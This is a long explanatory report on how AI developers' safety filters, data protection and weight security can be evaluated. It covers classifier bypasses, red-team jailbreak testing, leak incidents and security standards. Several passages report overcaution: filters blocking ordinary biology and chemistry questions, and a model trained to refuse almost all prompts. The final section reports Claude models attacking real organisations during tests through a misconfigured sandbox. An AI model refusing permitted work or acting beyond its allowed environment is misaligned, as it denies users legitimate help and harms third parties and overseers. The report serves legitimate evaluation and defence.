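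In June 2026, after Amazon researchers found a way around the filter, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also flagged routine programming work more often. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure for the increase.

Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter, which at launch blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), staff rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the mix of questions was the same, the new filter allows most of the requests that previously triggered a fallback.

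Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally reacted to requests involving harmful and dual-use research, but didn't publish how many of these the old and new versions missed. Outsiders can therefore see how users benefited but can't tell whether safety suffered. The next model, Fable 5.1, had fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch, but Anthropic still expected Fable 5.1's filters to trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

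Anthropic's billing rules suggest which filters it trusts. It charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, including those in biology, because it measured few false positives in these categories as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity. Under these rules, a biologist may be charged for a harmless question that is blocked by mistake. The rules can be checked, so they are grade 2 evidence, but the false-positive rates would be more useful.

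### Anthropic's classifiers and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. These rules are separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave. The version that Cunningham and colleagues tested screens for assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The filter works in two stages. As the model writes, it computes many internal numbers called activations. A simple formula, known as a linear probe, turns them into a harm score. The probe needs very little extra computation because the activations already exist. In one example from the paper, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system averages the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

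If the score is high enough, the conversation goes to a separate classifier that reads the question and answer together. The final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The researchers found that combining them worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes.

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3Guard, a content filter that anyone can download. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. One reads a complete text, and the other scores each token as the model writes and raises a flag only after two suspicious tokens in a row. Both sort text into "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". Customers can choose to treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

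The Qwen team reports results as F1 scores. These combine precision (P), the share of flags that are correct, with recall (R), the share of harmful items that the filter catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A perfect filter scores 100 when P and R are percentages.

| | Anthropic's production system | Qwen3Guard, largest version |
|---|---|---|
| What it looks for | Help with four kinds of weapons | Nine categories, from violence to copyright |
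| Who can run it | Anthropic | Anyone |
| Result on harmful material | One serious weakness found in about 198,000 attack attempts | F1 of 83.9 on English answers and 87.1 on Chinese answers |
| Refusals in real use | 0.05% of all queries | Benchmark results only |
| Cost | About 1% more computing power | Depends on which of three sizes the customer runs |

The two teams measured different things on different material, so these results don't show which filter is better. Both results are grade 4 evidence from the developer itself, and both look less impressive on a closer reading.

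Anthropic's 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 ending on January 1, 2026. The filter ran in a shadow deployment, judging conversations without acting on them. It sent about 5.5% to the second stage. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries but defines it as the share of all queries refused. False positives therefore made up at most 0.05% of traffic, and nobody outside Anthropic can tell what share of the refusals were correct.

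In the paper's own comparison, the refusal rate is about a third lower than the previous generation's 0.073%. Anthropic also presents it as an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% reported for its original system. Two intermediate versions refused less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The clearer improvements are in resistance to attack and in computation, which fell to 3.5% of what the previous generation needed.

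To test that resistance, people spent about 1,700 hours trying to get detailed answers to eight weapons questions. One attack worked on more than five of the questions, but none worked on all eight. Such a result depends on who the testers are. An earlier two-stage version also survived the organised testing on all eight questions, but experts outside that programme later defeated it with considerable effort and automated tools.

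Qwen3Guard's averages have a different problem. For each test, the Qwen team used whichever mode, strict or loose, scored higher. On English prompts, the largest version averages 90.0 this way, ahead of 87.0 for the best rival. But a customer usually has to pick one mode without knowing which will suit the next request. Averaging the team's own scores for each mode separately gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, both slightly below that rival.

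The two modes score so differently because the tests have different rules. On the Aegis test, strict mode scores 91.4 and loose mode 76.0. On OpenAI's moderation test, strict mode scores 68.8 and loose mode 81.3. The filter is the same on both tests, so a single score partly measures whether the filter's rules match the test's.

### What "we block 95%" leaves out

Anthropic reported that its first classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%, which means they stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked on the model without them. It also reported the increase in refusals, which many companies would leave out.

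Blocking 95% of harmful requests is, on its own, little evidence that a filter can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because a filter that blocked 95% of all requests at random would also stop about 95% of the harmful ones.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are harmful. If its filter catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, then each day it stops 950 harmful requests, misses 50, and blocks about 50,000 harmless ones.

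The share of blocks that are correct is

pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the false-positive rate. Here it is 950 out of 50,945, or 1.9%. More than 98% of the people who see a refusal asked for something harmless.

The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, and on the false-positive rate. All the filters in this table catch 95% of harmful requests:

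| Share of requests that are harmful | False-positive rate | Harmful requests stopped per day | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 95,000 | 49,500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 950 | 50,000 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 950 | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | 9 or 10 | 50,000 | 0.02% |

Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% in the original example would stop 40 more harmful requests a day, but still only 1.9% of blocks would be correct. Cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth instead would raise that share to 16%. This is why developers work so hard on differences that look tiny, such as 0.38% against 0.05%.

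A filter can be worth using even if most of its blocks are mistakes. The filter in the example inconveniences about 53 harmless users for each harmful request it stops. That may be justified if the harm is a biological weapon and the harmless users still get an answer from a slightly weaker model, but it clearly isn't for mild insults. Since nearly all blocked users would be innocent, the developer shouldn't punish people automatically after one block.

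It also limits human review. If each of the 50,945 blocks took one minute to check, the work would fill 106 eight-hour shifts every day. A company that promises human review should say what fraction of blocks its staff see and how it picks those blocks.

A filter's false-positive rate depends heavily on the questions used to test it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's first version, reports a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA. A company could truthfully quote the first rate to a chemistry department whose researchers would see a rate closer to the second.

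The catch rate has the same weakness. Attacks collected last year are easier to block than attacks invented after the filter's release, particularly if the developer trained on similar ones. At the same catch rate, 50 misses a day become 500 if traffic grows tenfold. Harmful users can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but a 95% catch rate per request still gives much less protection against someone who keeps trying than against someone who tries once, which is the main argument for acting on accounts as well as messages.

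### Downloaded models and visible reasoning

A hosted filter, like Alibaba's moderation system, isn't included when someone downloads an open-weight model. Anthropic's models aren't open-weight, but they show how much can depend on a filter. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. In tests of the earlier version 5, Anthropic found that Fable performed about as well at hacking as the older Opus 4.8, because Fable's filters redirected the requests to Opus 4.8. Mythos scored far higher. If Fable's weights leaked, whoever had them would have the abilities of Mythos.

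Alibaba reduces this problem by publishing Qwen3Guard, but can't make anyone use it. The Qwen team also used the filter to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer more safely, and that change stays in the weights. When the team rewarded the model only for safe answers, a filter from outside Alibaba rated 100% of its answers safe, but the model refused 96.6% of the test prompts. Most of these prompts were harmful, yet the model had largely learned to refuse instead of finding a safe way to help. When the team also rewarded helpfulness and penalised refusals, the safety rating was 98.1% and the refusal rate fell to 5.3%. These results are for the model running without written reasoning.

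Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text needs filtering too. A model may work through a dangerous method in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer, but users who can read the reasoning still get the method.

CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group tested the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 and found that 6% of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. They called this a new type of content-security risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, which summarises CAICT's Chinese report. Without knowing which prompts the testers chose, it is hard to tell how common this is in ordinary use. "Sensitive" may also cover political subjects, not just dangerous ones. Still, the finding shows that checking only the final answers can miss a problem.

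A model's reasoning is harder to filter than its answers because it is long, informal and full of ideas that the model later rejects. When Qwen3Guard checked ordinary answers as they appeared, in nearly 86% of cases its first flag fell in the sentence that human reviewers had marked. With reasoning included, it caught unsafe content within 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, in about 67% of cases. That delay is acceptable if the platform briefly holds the text back, but users who see each word immediately may read most of a dangerous passage before the filter reacts.

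### When a filter works well for another purpose

A filter can be accurate, fast and well maintained while serving a purpose that has little to do with preventing harm. For example, Alex Colville checked three Chinese chatbots for the China Media Project. Besides the question about Uyghur exchange programmes, Colville asked Zhipu's model about Taiwan's democratisation. The model replied that "there is no such thing as a 'democratization process' in Taiwan".

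The question came from a sample set that a key body in drafting China's standard helped create. The set treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible extremism. The model's answer is a success by those rules, so a company could count it in its safety statistics even though a user who wanted to learn about Taiwan's history got a false answer.

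Some of these answers may come from training rather than a filter, as DeepSeek's stock reply probably did. Users see the same result either way, but the difference matters to a customer who plans to download the model and hopes to avoid the political controls, because any learned in training come with the download.

Qwen3Guard labels the category of each unsafe text, which makes its political filtering easier to see. The Qwen team defines "politically sensitive topics" as deliberate, demonstrable and potentially harmful falsehoods about governments, history or public figures. On its in-house political test in Chinese, the largest version scored 88.6 on prompts in strict mode, while seven rival filters scored between 5.7 and 48.3. The rivals' rules may not have included this category. Without the test questions, an outsider can't tell how many concern real falsehoods and how many concern opinions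 that the Chinese government rejects. A foreign customer could ignore this label and use the others.

Filters can also serve commercial purposes. One of Anthropic's refusal categories covers requests that could help develop competing AI models, which its commercial terms restrict. Anthropic notes that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger it. A count of "blocked requests" that includes this category therefore overstates how much harm the filters prevented. The remedy in both countries is to ask for results by category.

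### Checks that an outsider can run

An outsider can learn a lot about a content filter by sending harmless requests from an ordinary account and recording the results in a spreadsheet. The first step is to read the service's terms, which may restrict automated testing. Outsiders don't need to request dangerous material or try to defeat the filter. Authorised researchers should do that testing, and Anthropic runs a reporting programme for them.

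The tester starts with clearly benign prompts and borderline but legitimate ones, preferably from the tester's own work. A hospital might use 100 questions its staff have asked about overdoses, infections and poisons. A colleague should agree in advance that each prompt deserves an answer. The tester sends each prompt several times, each time in a new conversation, because the model's wording varies and an output filter may stop only some versions.

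Everyday prompts are a poor way to check a very low refusal rate. A tester would need to send about 6,000 harmless requests without a single block to support a claim that a filter blocks fewer than 0.05% of them. Borderline questions from one profession reveal problems sooner, as the 26% rate in graduate chemistry suggests.

The next step is to repeat the prompts in several languages, with a fluent speaker checking the translations. Filters can be much weaker outside the language they were built for. In the Qwen team's tests of harmful prompts, a filter called WildGuard scored 93.9 in English and 17.3 in Arabic. The team's own filter, Qwen3Guard, scored 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic in strict mode, but 75.3 in Indonesian. A tester who uses only harmless prompts can't measure how much harmful content a filter misses, but can find out whether it refuses speakers of one language more often.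 Images need a separate check, because a company can filter text well and still fail with images, as xAI did with Grok.

Testers should send the same prompts through both the consumer app and the API, the connection that programmers use. Results can differ because of extra filters or hidden instructions in the app. The API may also give more information. Anthropic's API shows whether a classifier stopped the request, which category it named, if any, and which model answered. After a blocked request falls back to a weaker model, later messages in the same conversation may go straight to that model for about an hour, so a tester who doesn't start a new conversation could count one block many times.

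Some interventions make answers worse instead of refusing the request. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported in *Behold Mythos!* that, at launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately worse answers about building cutting-edge AI. Anthropic's guide now lists this subject among its refusal categories, which customers can record. If a service doesn't report such changes, the tester has to compare the quality of its answers with those from another model.

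Filters can also distort ordinary performance tests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the same newsletter, describes independent tests in which Fable 5's score on difficult science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. A low score may therefore reflect the filter more than the model's ability. Testers should separately report the questions the model answered, those that went to a fallback and those that got no answer.

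When a hosted open-weight model refuses harmless prompts, a tester can run the same prompts on a downloaded copy without any added filter. If the copy also refuses, the refusal probably comes from training. If the copy answers, the refusal probably came from the hosted service, provided that the model version and instructions are the same.

Finally, the tester should keep the prompts and repeat them after every announced update, recording the date, model version, language and result. A tester who ran them before and after Anthropic's August change could have checked whether health questions really got through more often. If refusals fall sharply, the tester should ask the developer for the miss rate on the same harmful test set before and after the change, because testing with harmless prompts can't show whether the new filter also misses more harmful requests.

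## Protecting user data, training data and model weights

Content filters create logs of private conversations, which the developer has to protect along with its training data and model weights. Each of these assets faces different threats, though companies often describe the protection of all three with a single phrase such as "enterprise-grade security".

| Asset | Main threats | Can the developer undo the damage? |
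|---|---|---|
| User conversations and uploaded files | Leaks, snooping by staff, reuse for training without permission | Rarely. A user can change a leaked password but can't take back a leaked medical question |
| Training data | Planted material, personal information, theft by competitors | Partly. The developer can remove bad data but may have to retrain the model |
| Model weights | Theft by outsiders, copying by insiders | No. Whoever has a copy can run it without filters or account bans |

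### User conversations and uploaded files

When a lawyer uploads a confidential contract to a chatbot, the developer should first classify the file by giving it a label that determines who may open it, where staff may copy it and how long the company keeps it. Chat data is hard to classify because one conversation can contain both a recipe and a medical diagnosis, so a cautious developer treats every conversation as sensitive.

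Encryption scrambles the contract in transit and on disk, so a thief who takes the disk without the key gets nothing useful. But the service has to decrypt the contract before the model can process it, and an attacker with a valid login sees the same readable text. Uber had this problem through Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses. On October 6, 2026, Fireworks found that someone had used its internal credentials. David (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI Breach* that the attacker used them to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, and that Uber's alerts never went off.

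Least-privilege access limits such damage by giving each person and program only the access it needs. A support worker might see one conversation for one day. The coding tool Cursor, another Fireworks customer, had given Fireworks a key to a store of coding-agent records that contained unprotected credentials. This exposure led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. A narrower key would have helped, as would removing the credentials before sharing the records.

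Logging records who opened the contract and when. It can reveal an employee who reads customers' files out of curiosity, if the employee can't edit the log and somebody reviews it.

Retention rules set how long the company keeps the contract. Deleting it may remove it from the lawyer's screen while copies remain in backups, safety logs and suppliers' systems, so a good policy sets a deadline for erasing each kind of copy. A court can override the policy, as a US court did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted ChatGPT conversations for a copyright case. If the developer has already trained a model on the contract, deleting the file doesn't reliably remove what the model learned from it.

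### DeepSeek's open database

In January 2025, DeepSeek left a database open to anyone on the internet. The cloud-security company Wiz found it and saw more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. The researchers needed only simple database queries to get the data, according to CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet*. An intruder would also have had full control over the database and could have changed or deleted records.

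This was a failure of basic controls. A password or a rule that blocked outside connections would have kept strangers out, and keeping secret keys out of the logs would have made a leak less serious. A month earlier, DeepSeek had signed the Chinese industry commitments, which include the promise to restrict access to operational data. Nolan (2025) reported in *Researchers say DeepSeek left sensitive information exposed, including users’ chat histories* that DeepSeek's app had also just reached number one in Apple's App Store.

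Wiz told DeepSeek immediately, and DeepSeek promptly secured the database. That was a good response, although an outsider had to prompt it. Someone else may have copied the data first, and only DeepSeek's access records, if it kept any, could show whether that happened.

The exposure is strong evidence that DeepSeek's access controls failed in January 2025, but readers can infer little from it about the company's security almost two years later. DeepSeek could provide newer evidence by publishing what caused the mistake and how it now searches for exposed databases.

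### Two million prompts with planted secrets

Developers also promise business customers that they won't keep the customers' data. This is usually hard to check, but in 2026 researchers at the security company Dragos found a way to do it using canary tokens, which are fake secrets that raise an alarm when someone uses them (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*).

From July to November, the team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and credentials such as keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If a person or program visited a link or tried a key, the researchers knew which prompt had been read.

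*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three companies that host models. None of the companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the planted keys within hours. Moore's explanation was that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

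Some stolen requests were flagged for zero data retention, a setting under which a provider shouldn't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Opting out of training is a separate setting. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosting companies, a customer who only turns off training can still end up with a provider that stores the data, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026).

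Dragos also found that the systems of one Chinese AI lab had visited the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of the requests that asked for no data collection or no retention. Reuters later identified the lab as MiniMax, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

MiniMax responded on November 24 that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests that other companies forwarded to it, stored the links in security logs and automatically visited some of them. It deleted the stored links and turned the mechanism off on the forwarding routes it had confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

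That explanation is plausible, because security software often opens links to look for malware, and Dragos saw large US providers visit links too. But it is a grade 1 account, and it conflicts with Reuters's report that "unidentified parties" made the visits. An independent investigator could compare the network addresses in Dragos's records with the ones MiniMax's monitoring system used. Even by its own account, MiniMax kept part of what customers had asked it not to keep. The visits are grade 3 evidence that the no-retention setting didn't work as customers would expect.

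In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced that it had dropped three providers and removed the zero-retention label from 125 connections to models, some only as a precaution. It is also adapting the canary test to run continually.

A canary test can prove a leak, but it can also miss one. A thief may copy a prompt without trying the key planted in it, and a company can store a prompt for years without opening its link.

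### Training data and the Mercor breach

Filtering deals with harmful material found when staff inspect the training data, but other controls have to protect the data afterwards. After approving a dataset, the developer can compute its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter. Before training, staff compute the fingerprint again and check that the two match. This catches later tampering but not a poisoned document that got through the original inspection.

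Least privilege for training data means separating permission to read it from permission to change it. A second person should approve every change, so that one bribed or careless employee can't add material alone. The developer should also record which datasets went into each model. If a source later turns out to contain poisoned documents, staff will know which models to retest or retrain.

Software can replace names, phone numbers and identity numbers in training data with placeholders, but it often misses indirect clues, such as a rare job combined with the name of a village. Personal details left in the data can reach strangers, because a model can memorise passages that appear many times in its training data and repeat them.

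Training data can also be stolen from a developer's suppliers. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help create training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that the company confirmed a breach in spring 2026 that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. The attackers got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects software to AI models, so a weakness in software used by a supplier put the developers' data at risk.

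Meta stopped its work with Mercor, and contractors on its projects couldn't log hours. One of those projects, Chordus, taught models to check answers against several internet sources. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated how the breach might have exposed its proprietary training data, and it stressed that user data was unaffected, according to LLMBase. That assurance doesn't cover model weights or settle whether training data was exposed. The Next Web (2026) reported that Anthropic had not commented publicly on its own exposure by April 4.

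The Next Web also pointed out that competitors can copy a dataset more easily than a training method, so the instructions Mercor gave its experts may have been worth more than their answers. Such know-how is hard to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal it and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it.

Developers can reduce this risk by splitting a project among suppliers, removing its purpose from the instructions and setting a date by which each supplier must delete its copy. But splitting work makes quality harder to control, and experts who don't know a task's purpose may do it badly. A customer can at least ask a developer which suppliers hold its data and how quickly the developer could cut one off.

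### How developers guard model weights

Weights are files, and someone who copies them gets the result of an expensive training run. They must be in a computer's working memory whenever the model runs, so the developer can't simply lock them away. Staff should first find every copy. *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

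Two-person approval means that nobody can access the model weights without a second person's approval. It protects against a single dishonest employee and against an outsider who has stolen one employee's login. It works badly if the approver gets 50 requests a day and approves them all, so it is useful to ask how many requests were refused.

Limits on outgoing data use the fact that weights are very large. If a model's files contain S bytes and the connection carries B bits per second, copying them takes at least

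t = 8S / B

seconds. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a trillion bytes. At 10 billion bits per second, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. At 10 million bits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice.

The limit has to leave room for customers' answers, but text needs little bandwidth. A service that sends a million tokens per second at four bytes each needs 32 million bits per second. A thief who took over that whole connection would need almost three days and would block every customer's answer. Using only 1% of it to avoid attention would take more than nine months.

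Attackers can shorten these times by compressing the weights, and a limit on network traffic does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Developers of open-weight models have less to protect after release, but they still need to guard unreleased models and keep anyone from replacing the public files with a tampered version.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system secure means little unless you say which attackers it can stop. In a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights. A developer reaches a level if it can probably stop the attackers listed for that level.

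| Level | Attackers | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state cyber organisations in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
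| SL5 | The most capable states in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The report covers 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. A developer with excellent encryption may still be at SL1 or SL2 if it leaves one of the other routes open. The recommended measures include keeping weights on a few tightly controlled systems, giving fewer people access, and using hardware that keeps data encrypted even while a program works on it.

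SL5 is so demanding that its requirements are still being developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* presents a first revision for AI data centres. A developer that claims SL5 protection today would need extraordinary evidence. Customers learn something useful when a developer names SL3 as its current level and SL4 as its target.

The levels are hard for outsiders to verify. Nobody can confirm that a developer meets SL4 by counting past thefts, because the best attackers may leave no trace. The strongest practical test is to hire a skilled team, give it roughly the resources in the table and let it try to steal the weights. This test works better for SL3 than for SL5, because no private team can match a state's thousand specialists.

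### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard: the target and the controls

Anthropic has published both a security target and a description of how it tries to meet that target, so readers can compare the two. The company calls the safeguards in its safety framework AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards and splits them into deployment standards, which deal with misuse by users, and security standards, which deal mainly with theft.

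In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4. The security measures aim to stop sophisticated non-state attackers at every stage, from entering the network to copying the model weights.

| Task | What Anthropic disclosed | What an assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and detect intruders | More than 100 security controls | Results of attempted break-ins, including how long detection took |
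| Prevent one person from taking the weights | Two-person authorisation for access | The number of people with access, and of refused requests |
| Slow down copying | "Preliminary" limits on outgoing data | The limit, and who can grant exceptions |
| Keep malicious software off staff computers | Only approved programs can run | The number of exempt machines |
| Prevent harmful changes to systems | A stricter process for managing changes | A sample of changes with their approvals |

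The controls fit the target well. Limits on outgoing data are particularly relevant, because Anthropic chose them specifically to protect weights, while most of the others are good practice at any careful company. But the descriptions are grade 1 evidence, since outsiders can't check whether the controls run. The figure of 100 controls is also hard to interpret, because a company can count one control as five. Anthropic expected its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

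The policy in force at the time called for better evidence from independent validation of the company's risk assessment, an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they worked in practice, and regular tests by expert attackers. A published result from one of these checks would be grade 3 evidence. The policy also covered copies of the models in partners' data centres.

Anthropic replaced several of the specific security measures in its original 2023 policy with broader criteria in a later version. Broad criteria let security staff adopt better methods as they appear, but also make a breach of the policy harder to prove.

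On May 14, 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic changed a footnote about which attackers the standard covered. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a "minor revision" in its public list of changes. The change is arguably reasonable because a skilled employee with legitimate access is among the hardest attackers to stop. But Anthropic narrowed the standard just before having to meet it, and didn't publish evidence that would show whether its controls could have met the old one.

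The change also means that ASL-3 isn't the same as RAND's SL3, despite the matching number. SL3 includes insider threats, so treating the two as equivalent would credit Anthropic with protection that its policy explicitly left out.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy as version 3.0, with regular risk reports and outside review. The 2025 disclosures describe security at the time of Claude Opus 4, so they can't show how well the company protects Claude Fable 5.2, a much more attractive target.

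### How to read a security certificate

Developers often display badges for three standards. Each involves an outside auditor, but the auditors examine different things.

| | What it covers | What the auditor does | Where the detail is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security | Checks that the company assesses its risks, chooses controls and operates them. A certificate usually lasts three years, with yearly visits | The scope on the certificate, and the Statement of Applicability, which lists included and excluded controls |
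| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Checks policies, responsibilities, and risk and impact assessments | The scope, including which AI systems it covers |
| SOC 2 | Controls at a service company. Security is compulsory; availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional | Type 1 examines design on one date. Type 2 also tests operation over a period, often six to 12 months | The full report, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement |

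The first thing to check on a certificate is the name of the certified entity. A developer that rents computers from a cloud company may point to that company's certificate, which covers the buildings and machines but not the developer's staff or code. Similarly, a certificate for a large group's cloud business may not cover the group's AI laboratory.

Which product an audit covers also matters. A SOC 2 report on a company's paid business service provides no evidence about its free chatbot, which may store data differently and have different rules on using it for training. The report also may not cover the systems that hold unreleased weights. Companies have a commercial reason to audit the systems that hold customers' data, because customers are buying the service.

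A Type 2 report also covers only a set period. If that period is January to June, the report won't reflect a database that someone opened to the internet in July. Companies sometimes offer a letter to cover the gap until the next report, but management writes that letter, so it is grade 1 evidence.

The full Type 2 report is grade 3 evidence for the controls that the auditor tested. It lists each test and any exceptions. Suppose the auditor checked 25 former employees and found that two had kept their access for a week after leaving. The auditor might still give a favourable opinion, but a customer worried about insiders would want to know. The report also identifies the suppliers that the auditor left out and the controls that the customer has to operate. If a company like Mercor were one of the excluded suppliers, a clean report would give no assurance against a breach there.

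ISO certification also involves some testing of how controls operate, but the public certificate doesn't include the results. It shows which entity is certified, the scope and the expiry date, and the issuing body can confirm whether it is still valid.

None of these certificates shows that a model behaves safely. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closest in subject because it requires a company to assess and manage AI risks, but the company decides how much risk to accept. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers and no limit on how much help a model may give with weapons. A company could therefore pass the audit and still release a model that gives dangerous advice.

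### What outsiders can check without access

Anyone can compare a developer's privacy terms for its free, paid and business versions, save dated copies and look for changes. The important points are whether the company trains on conversations by default, which suppliers receive them, how long it keeps them after a user deletes them, and whether it keeps flagged ones longer. Readers in mainland China can also compare the terms with the Interim Measures, which forbid providers of services offered to the public from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or giving users' records to others.

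**Deletion.** In the EU and some other places, users can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which lets a tester check whether it deletes conversations as promised. The tester has a few harmless conversations, requests the data, deletes the conversations, and requests the data again after the promised deadline. If the deleted text comes back, the company has broken its promise. If it doesn't, the company has removed the text from the records it searches, but copies may survive in backups or in data no longer linked to the user's name.

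**Exposed services.** Public records list many of a company's web addresses, and commercial search engines for internet-connected machines show which of them accept connections. A customer's security team can use these sources to look for databases that shouldn't be public. The team should report anything suspicious without logging in or reading the contents, since either may be illegal. A clean result applies only to the day of the check.

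A customer can put canary tokens (fake keys and unique links) in its prompts, as Dragos did, and treat any use of them as a sign that someone has read the text. Some normal features of the service may also open links, so the customer should check for these before drawing conclusions.

**Breach notices.** Several US states publish the notices that companies send them about stolen personal data. Notices in three states showed that the Fireworks theft affected at least 7,870 people, according to Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. The notices described a third-party provider, which Uber confirmed was Fireworks. The laws requiring these notices generally cover items such as licence numbers, so the theft of a training method or a model's weights may never lead to one.

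Outsiders cannot check other claims: how many employees can read conversations, whether stored data is encrypted, whether the developer kept a customer's files out of training, and whether anyone has copied the weights. A large customer or regulator can ask for the full SOC 2 Type 2 report, a summary of the latest break-in attempt by hired testers, and the number of people with access to the weights. The summary should state whether the testers reached the weights and how long staff took to notice them.

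## What incidents show about a safety programme

Outsiders can't see most of a developer's controls, but an incident gives them a partial view. The developer doesn't choose which controls an incident tests, and outsiders may be able to check its account against records held by victims or regulators. For instance, DeepSeek's exposed database was better evidence about its access controls than the commitments the company had signed a month earlier.

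Incidents are a skewed sample of how a control performs because they leave out the days when it worked. One incident is therefore poor evidence of how often a control fails, but much better evidence of how quickly a company notices a failure and what it does next.

### Six questions to ask

1. **Who detected it?** If the developer's own monitors did, they work at least in that area. If a victim or a journalist did, the company may have missed other cases too.
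2. **How long did it run?** Measure from the first harmful action to the last. Companies can make a response look faster by starting the clock at the alert.
3. **Which control should have caught it?** Check what the company had written before the incident. It may never have had a suitable control, or it may have had one that didn't work on the day.
4. **Who could stop it?** Someone needs the authority and a working technical means, and has to be awake.
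5. **When did the company disclose it?** Victims, regulators and the public may find out months apart.
6. **What changed afterwards?** A new policy is weaker evidence than a new test result, and the same kind of failure may return by another route.

### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can hack by giving it an invented target to break into. In four incidents, Claude models attacked real organisations during these tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in test environments built by the security company Irregular had left a connection open. The models ran without their usual content filters because the tests were meant to measure their own abilities.

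Anthropic found the incidents itself, but it started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reviewing 141,006 test runs on July 23 and stopped all cybersecurity tests that day. They identified three incidents on July 24, notified Irregular and the affected organisations on July 27, and published the report on July 30.

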